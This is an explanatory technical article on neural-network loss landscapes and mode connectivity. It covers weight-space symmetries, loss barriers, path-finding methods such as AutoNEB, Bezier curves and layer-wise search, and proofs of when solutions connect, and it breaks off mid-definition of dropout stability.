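# The geometry of neural-network weight space: low-loss paths between trained networks and their use in adapting them

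## Weights, loss and paths between trained networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its weight space is the set of all values those weights can take, and each complete setting of them is a single point in that space. The space has one dimension per weight, which means hundreds of thousands of dimensions for small image classifiers and hundreds of billions for large language models. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same task end at distant points, but researchers have found curves between such points along which performance hardly changes. The shape of weight space matters in practice because every change to a trained network, from a small correction to a new skill, is a move from one point to another.

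The simplest common design passes an input through a series of layers. With three layers, the formula that Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, give for such a network reads

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

Each W is a matrix, a table of numbers that multiplies the previous layer's output. Each b is a list of offsets, and φ is a fixed activation function that acts on each number separately. The entries of the matrices and offset lists are the weights, and the places where φ acts are the hidden units. Common choices of φ are ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.

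Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples, each an input paired with a target output. The loss measures how badly the network fits them. For numerical targets it is usually the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the examples. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps: at the current point θ the algorithm computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves a short way against it,

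θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the length of the step. In practice each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which gives the method its usual name, stochastic gradient descent or SGD.

The loss surface is the loss pictured as a height above every point of weight space, and training moves downhill on it. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere, and a local minimum has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. At a saddle point the surface is level, but it rises in some directions and falls in others. A solution is a low-loss point that training has reached. Researchers also call solutions modes or minima, although training rarely stops at an exact minimum.

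### Why solutions come in sets

In large networks, the weights with the lowest loss typically form surfaces rather than isolated points, and counting equations shows why. Suppose a network has n weights, one output and d training examples, with n larger than d. Fitting one example exactly gives one equation in n unknowns, and the weights that satisfy it form a surface of dimension n − 1. Each further example normally removes one more dimension. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that, after at most an arbitrarily small change to the targets, the set of points with zero loss is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension n − d. If a network has several outputs, each example removes as many dimensions as there are outputs (*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, 2020).

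This count is informative for some real networks but not others. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Ten outputs on each of 50,000 images give 500,000 equations. One classifier, VGG-16, has 14.7 million weights, so the count leaves it more than 14 million free dimensions. The other, ResNet-20, has 274,000 weights, fewer than the number of equations, so the count doesn't establish any free dimensions for it.

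The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and a loss that can reach exactly zero, which excludes cross-entropy. Cooper proved that an exact fit is guaranteed only when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and most practical networks are far narrower. The 2020 paper predicts, without proof, that exact fits appear at much smaller widths.

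Function-preserving symmetries are the other reason for the abundance of solutions. These are changes to the weights that leave every output of the network as it was. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁x) + v₂φ(w₂x)

Swapping the pair (v₁, w₁) with the pair (v₂, w₂) only changes the order of the sum. In a larger network, the same operation reorders the units of a whole layer. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe this with a permutation matrix P, which shuffles the entries of a list. They replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, so that the next layer undoes the shuffle. By their count, a network with three layers of 512 units has 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings and the image classifier ResNet-50 has 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

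ReLU networks have a second symmetry. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so multiplying the weights into a unit by c and dividing the weights out of it by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Varying c smoothly therefore traces a curve of networks that all compute the same function. Reordering units, by contrast, is a discrete change. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that continuous symmetries enlarge a minimum into a connected set, while discrete ones only replicate it elsewhere. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have continuous symmetries, since in each attention head one can multiply the query weights by an invertible matrix and compensate in the key weights.

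Two solutions with equal loss may represent the same function or quite different ones. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that a network with more weights than it needs can represent many functions that behave alike on the training data but very differently on other inputs. Symmetries, by contrast, produce many points in weight space that all represent one function.

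### A network with two weights

Neither argument settles whether the solutions form one connected piece. The smallest interesting case is the network f(x) = abx, which has one hidden unit, no activation function and two weights, a and b. If the target is x itself and the only example is x = 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², which Sun and colleagues use as their first toy problem. The loss is zero exactly when ab = 1. This equation describes a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

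The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function but lie on different branches. Along any continuous path from one to the other, a goes from 1 to −1 and so passes through 0, where ab = 0 and the loss is (0 − 1)² = 1. No path has a lower maximum loss than the straight line, which reaches a maximum of exactly 1 at the origin.

Now add a second hidden unit, so that f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and set

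a = b = (cos t, sin t)

The coefficient of x is cos²t + sin²t, which is 1 for every t, so the output is correct for every input and the loss stays at zero along the whole path. At t = 0 both a and b equal (1, 0), which is the old solution (1, 1) with a second unit whose weights are zero. At t = π both equal (−1, 0), which is the old solution (−1, −1) with the same addition. The first unit's weights change sign at t = π/2, where they are zero and the second unit produces the whole output.

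Widening a network does not always connect its solutions. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) studies networks without activation functions in which every layer has the same width as the input and output. With two layers, the exact solutions form two separate pieces, however wide the network. The sign of a weight matrix's determinant separates them, as the sign of *a* did above, because the determinant cannot change sign without passing through zero. The two-unit example avoids this because its hidden layer is wider than its input and output. Extra width can also connect solutions in networks with activation functions. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, when a network is just large enough to fit its data and its solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order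 of their units, one extra unit per layer joins them all into a single zero-loss set.

### Curvature and the Hessian

Near a point θ, a small move δ changes the loss by approximately

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the Hessian decides what happens. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue that belongs to each gives the curvature of the loss along it. A large positive eigenvalue means a steep wall, a zero means the surface is flat to second order, and a negative one means the loss falls.

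For the loss (ab − 1)², the Hessian at (1, 1) has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). Its eigenvalues are 4, in the direction (1, 1) across the valley, and 0, in the direction (1, −1) along the hyperbola. At (10, 0.1) the function is the same, but the larger eigenvalue is about 200. More generally, Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature arbitrarily without changing the output. The curvature therefore depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute.

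Under the assumptions of Cooper's theorem, the Hessian at a zero-loss point has exactly d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues, one for each free dimension. Measurements on trained networks come close to this. Huang and Deng report that studies consistently find a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero, and Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, explains this pattern as the remnant of a nearby, more symmetric configuration. However, Cooper notes that trained networks also tend to have a few small negative eigenvalues, so they are near the bottom of a valley but not exactly on it.

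The Hessian of a model with 100 billion weights would have 10²² entries, too many to write out. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues for models up to that size from its products with single directions. Each product comes from the difference between two gradients, one computed slightly ahead of the current point along the direction and one slightly behind. These measurements describe the curvature of the loss surface around one solution, but they don't show what the surface is like between two solutions.

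### Barriers and connectivity

The loss barrier of a path is how far the loss rises along it above the level at its two ends. Two definitions are in use. Frankle and colleagues take the highest value on the path and subtract the mean of the two end values. In terms of the loss, for a path θ(s) with s running from 0 to 1, that is

max L(θ(s)) − ½[L(θ(0)) + L(θ(1))]

Entezari and colleagues compare each point on a straight line with a weighted average of the end losses, and take the largest excess:

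max { L((1 − s)θ₀ + sθ₁) − [(1 − s)L(θ₀) + sL(θ₁)] }

The two definitions give the same barrier when the endpoints have equal loss. If the endpoint losses are 0.1 and 0.5 and the loss rises linearly between them, the first definition gives a barrier of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the second gives zero. Entezari and colleagues chose the second for this reason. Recent papers still use both. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses the first and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses the second, so a reported barrier is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

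Two solutions are mode connected if some continuous path between them has a barrier close to zero, and linearly mode connected if the straight line between them does. The cutoff for "close to zero" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error instead of loss, tested 30 evenly spaced points on each line, and accepted a rise of less than 2%.

The loss can be high on the straight line between two networks even when a low-loss curve joins them. On the hyperbola, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on the same branch, so a curve of zero loss joins them. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (5.05, 5.05), where ab is about 25.5 and the loss is about 600. Zhao and colleagues proved that the barrier on a straight line can be arbitrarily large in any network that can fit its data exactly and allows this kind of rescaling between its last two layers. Their construction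 relies on very unbalanced weights, which Entezari and colleagues argue SGD tends to avoid. The result therefore shows that the definitions allow large barriers, but it gives little evidence of how often they occur between trained networks.

### What a path can hold constant

A path may be flat in several senses. Constant training loss is the weakest sense, because the loss is an average over training examples. The network can get worse on one example while improving on another, and the training loss doesn't measure how it performs on new data.

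Constant test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training, is closer to what users care about. It does not guarantee the first condition, because loss also depends on the classifier's confidence. A classifier that becomes less confident has a lower loss on its worst mistakes, so its overall loss can fall even as it makes more mistakes. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes straight lines on which loss fell below its level at the ends, but accuracy fell too. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on separate data and obtained one with a lower test loss than either, but not a higher accuracy. Accuracy also doesn't show which answers are right, so two classifiers that each score 90% on 10,000 test images can disagree on as many as 2,000 of them.

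A stricter requirement is that the network's outputs stay the same on a given dataset, which also keeps loss and accuracy on that data constant. Every point on Cooper's zero-loss surface meets this requirement for the training examples, because each output must equal its target. At any higher loss, constant loss does not guarantee constant outputs. Even when the requirement is met, outputs on other inputs can change. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every training example has x₂ = 0, then changing w₂ has no effect on the training outputs but changes the output for any input where x₂ is not 0.

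Keeping the outputs constant on all inputs is the strongest of the four, and the symmetries satisfy it. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) examines when a continuous path can keep the outputs constant in tanh networks with one hidden layer. For almost every setting of the weights, no such path exists, because the equivalent settings are isolated points that differ only in the order and signs of the units. If at least one unit is redundant, however, all the equivalent settings are connected, and if half the units would suffice, seven straight segments are enough to join any two. The network's internal working can still change along such a path, as it did when the second unit took over from the first in the two-unit example.

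### How far a network can move

Adapting a trained network requires a path that changes its outputs on new data and keeps them the same on old data. If all outputs stay fixed along the path, the network at the far end has learned nothing. Ordinary training on a new task does nothing to preserve the outputs on old data, and the loss of earlier performance that often follows is known as catastrophic forgetting.

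Distance in weight space is a poor guide to the risk of harming a network. In the two-weight network, going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers a distance of about 9 and doesn't change the function, while going from (1, 1) to (0, 0) covers 1.4 and destroys it. Large networks show a similar contrast. Kiss and colleagues moved a widened ResNet-20 in random directions, up to the distance that separated it from a second trained network whose units they had reordered to match. Accuracy barely changed. When they extended the line to five times that distance, accuracy held for a short stretch and then dropped sharply. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights but with the examples in a different order. Along the straight line between the two trained networks, error rose to the level of random guessing in every network they tried except the smallest. The networks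 in the two experiments differ in width, so the distances are not directly comparable, but direction matters at least as much as length.

A more useful measure of the distance between two networks would be how much their outputs differ on a chosen set of inputs. The practical question is then how far a network's weights can move before the outputs that matter begin to change, and whether the network can learn anything useful within that range.

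## Finding low-loss curves between separately trained networks

No known formula gives a low-loss curve between two large trained networks, so researchers search for one by fixing the two networks and using gradient descent to adjust the points between them. Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna made an early attempt in 2016, joining pairs of networks by chains of straight segments. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues report in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) that these chains worked for a digit classifier and a small language model. Freeman and Bruna struggled to keep test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at even 80% with AlexNet, a larger image classifier.

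Two more successful methods appeared in early 2018, one from Garipov's group and one from Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. Both groups worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes instead of ten.

### Bending a chain of networks

Draxler and colleagues adapted a method from molecular physics, where researchers look for the easiest route from one stable arrangement of atoms to another. The easiest route is the one whose highest point is lowest. For two networks θ₁ and θ₂, that means finding the path p that minimises

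max L(θ) over all θ on p

The method represents the path by a chain of points called pivots, each of which is a complete network. The first and last pivots stay fixed at the two solutions. In a simple mechanical version, springs of stiffness k connect neighbouring pivots, and gradient descent lowers the total energy

E = Σ L(pᵢ) + Σ ½k‖pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ‖²

This version works badly. If the springs are weak, the pivots slide away from high-loss regions and leave the highest part of the path unsampled. If the springs are stiff, they pull the chain straight, so it cuts corners through regions of high loss.

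The nudged elastic band avoids both problems by limiting the direction in which each force can act. Let τ be the unit vector along the path at a pivot. The loss moves the pivot only across the path, with the force

F = −[∇L(pᵢ) − (∇L(pᵢ)·τ)τ]

and the springs move it only along the path. The loss can therefore bend the chain but cannot make the pivots slide downhill, while the springs even out the spacing but cannot straighten the chain. Draxler and colleagues found no stiffness that worked for all their networks, so they left out the springs and respaced the pivots directly. Their full procedure, called AutoNEB, runs as follows:

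1. Place a few pivots at equal distances on the straight line between the two solutions.
2. Respace the pivots, compute the loss gradient at each one, remove the part that points along the path, and take a step. Repeat this 1,000 or 2,000 times.
3. Measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours. Where it is well above the value expected from the two neighbours, insert a new pivot.
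4. Return to step 2, for 14 rounds in all, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 along the way.

Step 3 matters because low loss at the pivots does not guarantee low loss between them. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a nudged elastic band for a network with 136 weights, in which points between neighbouring pivots had much higher loss than the pivots.

Draxler and colleagues applied AutoNEB to plain convolutional networks and to two deeper designs, ResNets and DenseNets, whose shortcut connections carry the output of earlier layers past later ones. The table gives some of their results. "Ends" is the average at the trained networks, and "highest" is the maximum along each path, averaged over paths.

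| Network and data | Training loss: ends | Training loss: highest | Test error: ends | Test error: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
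| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

The loss rises little along these paths compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. The rise is larger relative to the loss at the ends. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the highest loss on the path is about seven times the loss at the ends. An ordinary training run of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lasts 136 epochs (passes through the training data), and its loss drops below the path's peak at epoch 104. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, this happens at epoch 71, about halfway through training.

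The networks at the ends of the curves differed in which images they misclassified. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, a second network misclassified at most 70% of the test images that the first got wrong.

### What a path proves

The highest loss along any path between two networks is an upper limit on the barrier between them, so finding one low-loss path is enough to show that the barrier is low. If a search finds no such path, the barrier may still be low, because the method may have missed one.

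Results for separate pairs also combine. If one path joins A to B and another joins B to C, following both gives a path from A to C, so

L(A, C) ≤ max{L(A, B), L(B, C)}

where L(A, B) is the lowest possible maximum loss on a path from A to B. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each design and began by joining one of them to the other nine. Those nine paths already limit the barrier for all 45 pairs. The researchers then repeatedly removed the worst path and looked for a better detour through the other networks. The values in the table come from the best paths that remained, so they are lower than a single search would typically give.

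Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all points with loss below some low value form one connected region. Testing ten networks with the same design and training recipe cannot establish this, because there may be other solutions that SGD rarely reaches. For example, the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² has two separate branches of solutions, and someone who sampled only one branch would find every pair connected. Ruling out such cases requires a proof, and the available proofs cover much simpler networks.

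### Training a curve with one bend

Garipov and colleagues chose a simple type of curve in advance and trained its shape. Their quadratic Bezier curve between the solutions w₁ and w₂ is

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)p + t²w₂, with t running from 0 to 1

Here p is a control point, a further complete set of weights that pulls the curve towards itself. Only p changes during training. It starts halfway between the two solutions, where the curve is a straight line. Each training step then draws a random t between 0 and 1, computes the weights φ(t), and runs a batch of examples through that network. If g is the gradient of the loss at φ(t), the gradient for p is 2t(1 − t)g, and p moves a short way against it. Over many steps this lowers the average loss

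∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt

In the two-weight network, a single bend in the path can greatly reduce the maximum loss. The loss on the straight line between the solutions (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) reaches about 600. The maximum on the Bezier curve is about 29 with p at (0, 0) and about 10 with p at (−1, −1).

Garipov and colleagues also used a polygonal chain of two straight segments that meet at p. Both versions minimise the average loss along the curve, whereas AutoNEB tries to lower the highest loss on the path. A narrow peak in the loss barely raises the average, so researchers have to check the maximum separately after training.

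Many image classifiers have batch normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values using averages collected during training. A new point on the curve has no averages of its own, so Garipov and colleagues computed them with an extra pass over the data before testing each point. Without this, a network might score badly because of outdated averages, even if its weights were good.

The experiments covered VGG-16, a 158-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. On the straight line between two CIFAR-10 solutions, test error rose to 90% for VGG-16 (the error rate of random guessing with ten classes), 80% for the ResNet and 66% for the wide ResNet. On the trained curves, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant.

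More than one low-loss curve can connect the same two networks. Two polygonal chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 apart in weight space, while the networks themselves were 50 apart.

Overall accuracy was nearly constant along these curves, but the predictions changed, so the curves did not just rescale the weights of a single function. Garipov and colleagues tested this by forming ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks and usually make fewer errors than each one alone. They paired the network at t = 0 with a network at another point on the curve. The ensemble's error began to fall when the second network was at about t = 0.1, and from t = 0.4 onwards the pair did as well as an ensemble of the two end networks.

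This observation led to fast geometric ensembling, which combines copies of a network saved during one training run, without computing a curve. The method trains the network for about 80% of the usual time, then raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two to four epochs and saves a copy whenever the rate is lowest. With the training budget of a single ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the combined copies had an error of 20.2%, compared with 21.5% for one network. Two copies from the same run disagreed on 14.6% of test images, compared with 20.0% for two networks trained separately.

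### Solutions from different optimisers and settings

In the first experiments, the two networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their examples. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, asked whether a curve could also join networks from different training recipes. They trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change:

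- a batch size of 4,000 instead of 100
- the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of SGD
- a different learning-rate schedule
- a hundredfold reduction in weight decay, the pull that keeps weights small
- a larger spread of starting weights
- no random changes to the training images

A polygonal chain with one bend joined each variant to the reference network, and points along the chain had almost the same validation accuracy as its endpoints. Paths through the reference network therefore join all 21 pairs of networks. Some of these results were unexpected because earlier work had associated large batches with sharply curved minima and small batches with flatter ones.

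Gotmare and colleagues also connected two networks from a single training run in which the learning rate repeatedly jumped back up. Networks along the curve had lower training loss than the two endpoints but did worse on new data, so minimising training loss along a curve can lead to overfitting.

That study used optimisers common in 2018. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, a long-standing default for language models, with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a unit and spreads its updates more evenly across directions. The experiments used versions of the language model GPT-2 with about 30 or 50 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

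The method first aligns one model with the other by reordering its units and attention heads and rotating its internal representation, which leaves its output unchanged. It then trains a polygonal chain with one bend between the aligned model and the other. For pairs trained with the same optimiser on five text collections, the average barrier in validation loss after alignment was between 0.18 and 0.45 along the straight line and between 0.01 and 0.06 along the chain.

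A low-loss path could also join a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. Their validation losses were 3.51 and 3.48, and the highest loss at five points between them was 3.55. Along the path, a measure of how evenly a weight matrix in one layer acts across directions rose steadily from 61 to 140.

Because these results rely on alignment, they establish a path only to a reordered copy of the second model, not to the original. Reordering is a discrete change, so the original could still lie in a separate region. Zhang and colleagues also proved, in an example with only two hidden units, that AdamW and Muon can favour solutions that no zero-loss path joins.

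### Doubts about the early methods

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, had trouble reproducing both 2018 methods. They ran AutoNEB four times with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using the original code and standard settings. The four paths had maximum training losses of 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, far above the 0.032 that Draxler and colleagues reported.

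Part of the gap may come from selection. Draxler and colleagues searched among ten networks and replaced poor paths with detours through other networks, while Tian and colleagues judged each search on its own. The difference still matters in practice because someone with only two networks has no such detours.

Tian and colleagues base their criticism of the Bezier method on the code that Garipov and colleagues released. By default, the training script gives every run the same random starting weights. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and compared them layer by layer with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. When they gave the two networks different starting weights, the similarities were close to 0. They then tried to join two networks with different starting weights, and the training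 loss on the resulting curve exceeded 1.15.

The published curves may still have joined dissimilar networks. Garipov and colleagues wrote that they used different random initialisations and ran the curve experiments in TensorFlow, while the script that Tian and colleagues examined uses PyTorch. The failed attempt with different starting weights is more direct evidence against the method, but it covers only one pair of networks.

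### Moving one network towards another

Tian and colleagues proposed low-loss path finding, which moves one network towards the other in small steps and retrains it after each step. The path is the resulting sequence of networks rather than a curve optimised as a whole.

The procedure relies on a regularity in trained weights. If two networks have the same design and training settings, the weights in a given layer have an average near zero and almost the same variance in both. Each layer can therefore be treated as a point on a sphere around the origin, with nearly the same radius r for both networks. Two separately trained layers u and v are also almost perpendicular, so their midpoint satisfies

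‖(u + v)/2‖² ≈ (r² + r²)/4 = r²/2

Plain averaging thus halves the variance of the weights, which makes further training harder. To prevent this, the procedure returns the weights to the sphere after every move:

1. Move the selected layers a small fraction of the remaining distance towards the target, for example 0.1%.
2. Rescale the weights in each layer to restore their original variance.
3. Train on the original data until the loss falls below a chosen limit, or until a set number of steps has passed.
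4. Rescale again and save the result as the next point on the path.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this loop ran 35,000 times. The search's success depended largely on which layers were moved. Moving all layers together worked for a small digit classifier but failed for ResNet-18. Tian and colleagues recommend starting with the layers closest to the input and adding later ones in stages, while the earlier layers continue to move.

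Two networks trained with different settings may have spheres of different sizes. A second procedure then shrinks the weights of the network with the larger sphere, retraining it along the way, until the spheres match. Tian and colleagues used this procedure to join networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay. They say earlier methods had not covered this case, although Gotmare and colleagues had joined such networks in 2018.

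The main tests used ResNet-18, a convolutional network called DLA and a small image transformer. Each architecture was tested on at least ten pairs of networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. Training loss stayed below 0.1 on all the paths and varied little from pair to pair. With extra tuning, the loss on one ResNet-18 path stayed below 0.006. The method also worked for several other image classifiers, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, though some of these tests used a single pair.

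Each path is a list of separate networks, so Tian and colleagues also measured the loss at 50 points between neighbouring networks in a sample of cases, and found no barriers. The last network on a path does not exactly match the target, but the remaining distance in each layer is small.

The comparison with AutoNEB is not entirely fair, because it sets ResNet-18 against ResNet-20, which has far fewer weights despite its name. Draxler and colleagues had already found that barriers shrink as networks get larger. The new method is slower, taking 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for one ResNet-18 path, compared with about six and a half hours for AutoNEB on ResNet-20. It also does not control performance on new data, and test loss rose on the ResNet-18 paths while training loss stayed low.

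Because the results were so consistent, Tian and colleagues hypothesize that all solutions found by SGD may lie in one connected region. Their evidence, like that from 2018, consists of successful searches for low-loss paths between sampled pairs of networks, but it covers more designs and the results are more reliable.

### Curves beyond image classification

Most of these experiments used classifiers, whose loss depends on labelled examples. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied small networks that learn to solve a differential equation. In their first problem the network represents a function u(x) that must satisfy

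u″(x) + f(x) = 0, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

for a given f. One version of the loss measures how far the left side is from zero, and another measures a physical energy that is lowest at the correct solution. For each version, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard trained two networks from different starting weights and joined them with a Bezier curve. They chose the control point to keep the loss on the curve as close as possible to its value at one end, penalising falls as well as rises. In both cases the straight line had a high barrier and the curve was flat, so low-loss curves do not depend on labelled data or a classification loss.

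In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the layer-wise method to two larger types of model. One is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, trained on photographs of flowers from Flowers102. The other, NanoCLIP, matches images with captions and was trained on captioned photographs from Flickr30K. It has separate networks for images and text, which are trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its caption.

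Both models required changes to the procedure. The diffusion model compresses an image through successive layers and then expands it again, with shortcuts between corresponding layers on the two sides. Yao and colleagues moved the outermost layers on both sides first and worked inwards. For NanoCLIP, they alternated between two blocks of the image network and one layer of the text network. They also retrained with a version of Adam instead of SGD, because SGD often failed to bring the loss back down.

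They joined one pair of networks for each model. The highest training loss on the layer-wise paths was 0.03 for the diffusion model and 0.09 for NanoCLIP, whose training accuracy never fell below 95%. On AutoNEB's paths between the same pairs, the highest losses were 0.17 and 6.69, and NanoCLIP's training accuracy fell to 5% at one point. As in the comparison by Tian and colleagues, AutoNEB had no other networks to route its paths through. The layer-wise searches took 59 and 77 hours on a single graphics processor.

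Performance on other measures was less stable. Test loss on the diffusion path reached 0.15, although it was about 0.04 at the far end. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along this path and compared them with real images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score on which lower is better. Networks between the ends generally scored worse than those at the ends, even though their training loss was about the same.

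## Proofs that solutions are connected, and networks where they are not

The searches described so far cover only the pairs of networks that researchers tried, while a proof covers every pair that meets its conditions and shows what makes a low-loss path between them possible. In most known proofs, the path is possible because the networks have spare capacity, meaning hidden units they could do without.

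### Swapping two units

Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs has to learn

y₁ = ReLU(x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₂)

One solution uses the first hidden unit for x₁ and the second for x₂. Swapping the units gives another solution, but no zero-loss path joins the two. Let F be the matrix of the hidden units' responses to the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one row per input and one column per unit. A correct network satisfies FV = I, where V is the matrix of output weights and I is the identity matrix, so F must be invertible. At the first solution F has determinant 1. Swapping the units exchanges the columns of F, which changes the determinant to −1. Any continuous path between the two solutions must therefore pass through a point where the determinant is 0 and F is not invertible.

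Any continuous path between the solutions therefore passes through a point where the determinant is zero. At that point, FV has rank at most 1, so its total squared error relative to I is at least 1. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 2 on these inputs, so the loss along every path rises to at least half that value.

*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) proved a general version for networks with one hidden layer. The solutions are disconnected if the network can fit its data exactly and the data include as many linearly independent targets as there are hidden units. The second condition requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, so the theorem does not apply to a ten-class classifier with thousands of hidden units.

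In the two-unit example, a third hidden unit removes the barrier. Suppose its output weights start at zero, so it is idle:

1. Give unit 3 the incoming weights of unit 2, then shift unit 2's output weights to unit 3.
2. Unit 2 is now idle. Give it the incoming weights of unit 1, then shift unit 1's output weights to unit 2.
3. Unit 1 is now idle. Give it the incoming weights of unit 3, then shift unit 3's output weights to unit 1.

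Units 1 and 2 have now swapped roles, and the network's output has stayed the same on every input. The output stays the same because an idle unit contributes nothing to it, whatever the unit's incoming weights. Also, two units with the same incoming weights respond identically, so only the sum of their output weights matters.

If a network has no idle unit, merging two units can free one, though this usually raises the loss. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) describes a search that gradually brings the incoming weights of two units together. Once those weights are equal, one unit can replace both, and the freed unit makes it possible to reorder the layer in any way without raising the loss further.

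### Paths that keep every output constant

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts worked out exactly when such paths exist. With one input, the network computes

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

He calls the weights reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

- a unit has no effect on the output (aᵢ = 0)
- a unit ignores the input (bᵢ = 0)
- two units have the same incoming weight and offset
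- two units have opposite incoming weights and offsets, so their responses differ only in sign

A smaller network could compute the same function in exactly these cases. In each case, one or two straight segments free the redundant unit. Three more segments move any other unit into the free place: one copies its incoming weights, one shifts its output weight and one clears the old place. Swapping two units takes three such moves, or nine segments. If at least half the units are redundant, many units can move at once, which keeps the path to seven segments.

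Randomly chosen weights are almost never reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible weights may still matter because training does not choose weights at random. Trained networks are more likely to be approximately reducible, but computing exactly how close a network is to a reducible one is computationally intractable. The first three conditions also apply to the feed-forward layers of larger architectures, so individual paths of this kind exist there too, but the guarantee that all equivalent settings are connected may not carry over.

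### Dropout stability

Two separately trained networks usually compute different functions, so a path between them has to change the outputs without raising the loss. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues proved in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) that spare units make this possible too. Their condition is named after dropout, a training method that switches off random units.

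A solution θ is ε-dropout stable if, for every hidden layer i, we can switch off at least half the units in each hidden layer from i to the last, multiply the outputs of the remaining units in those layers by a common factor r, and keep the loss at or below L(θ) + ε. Only one suitable choice of units has to exist for each i.

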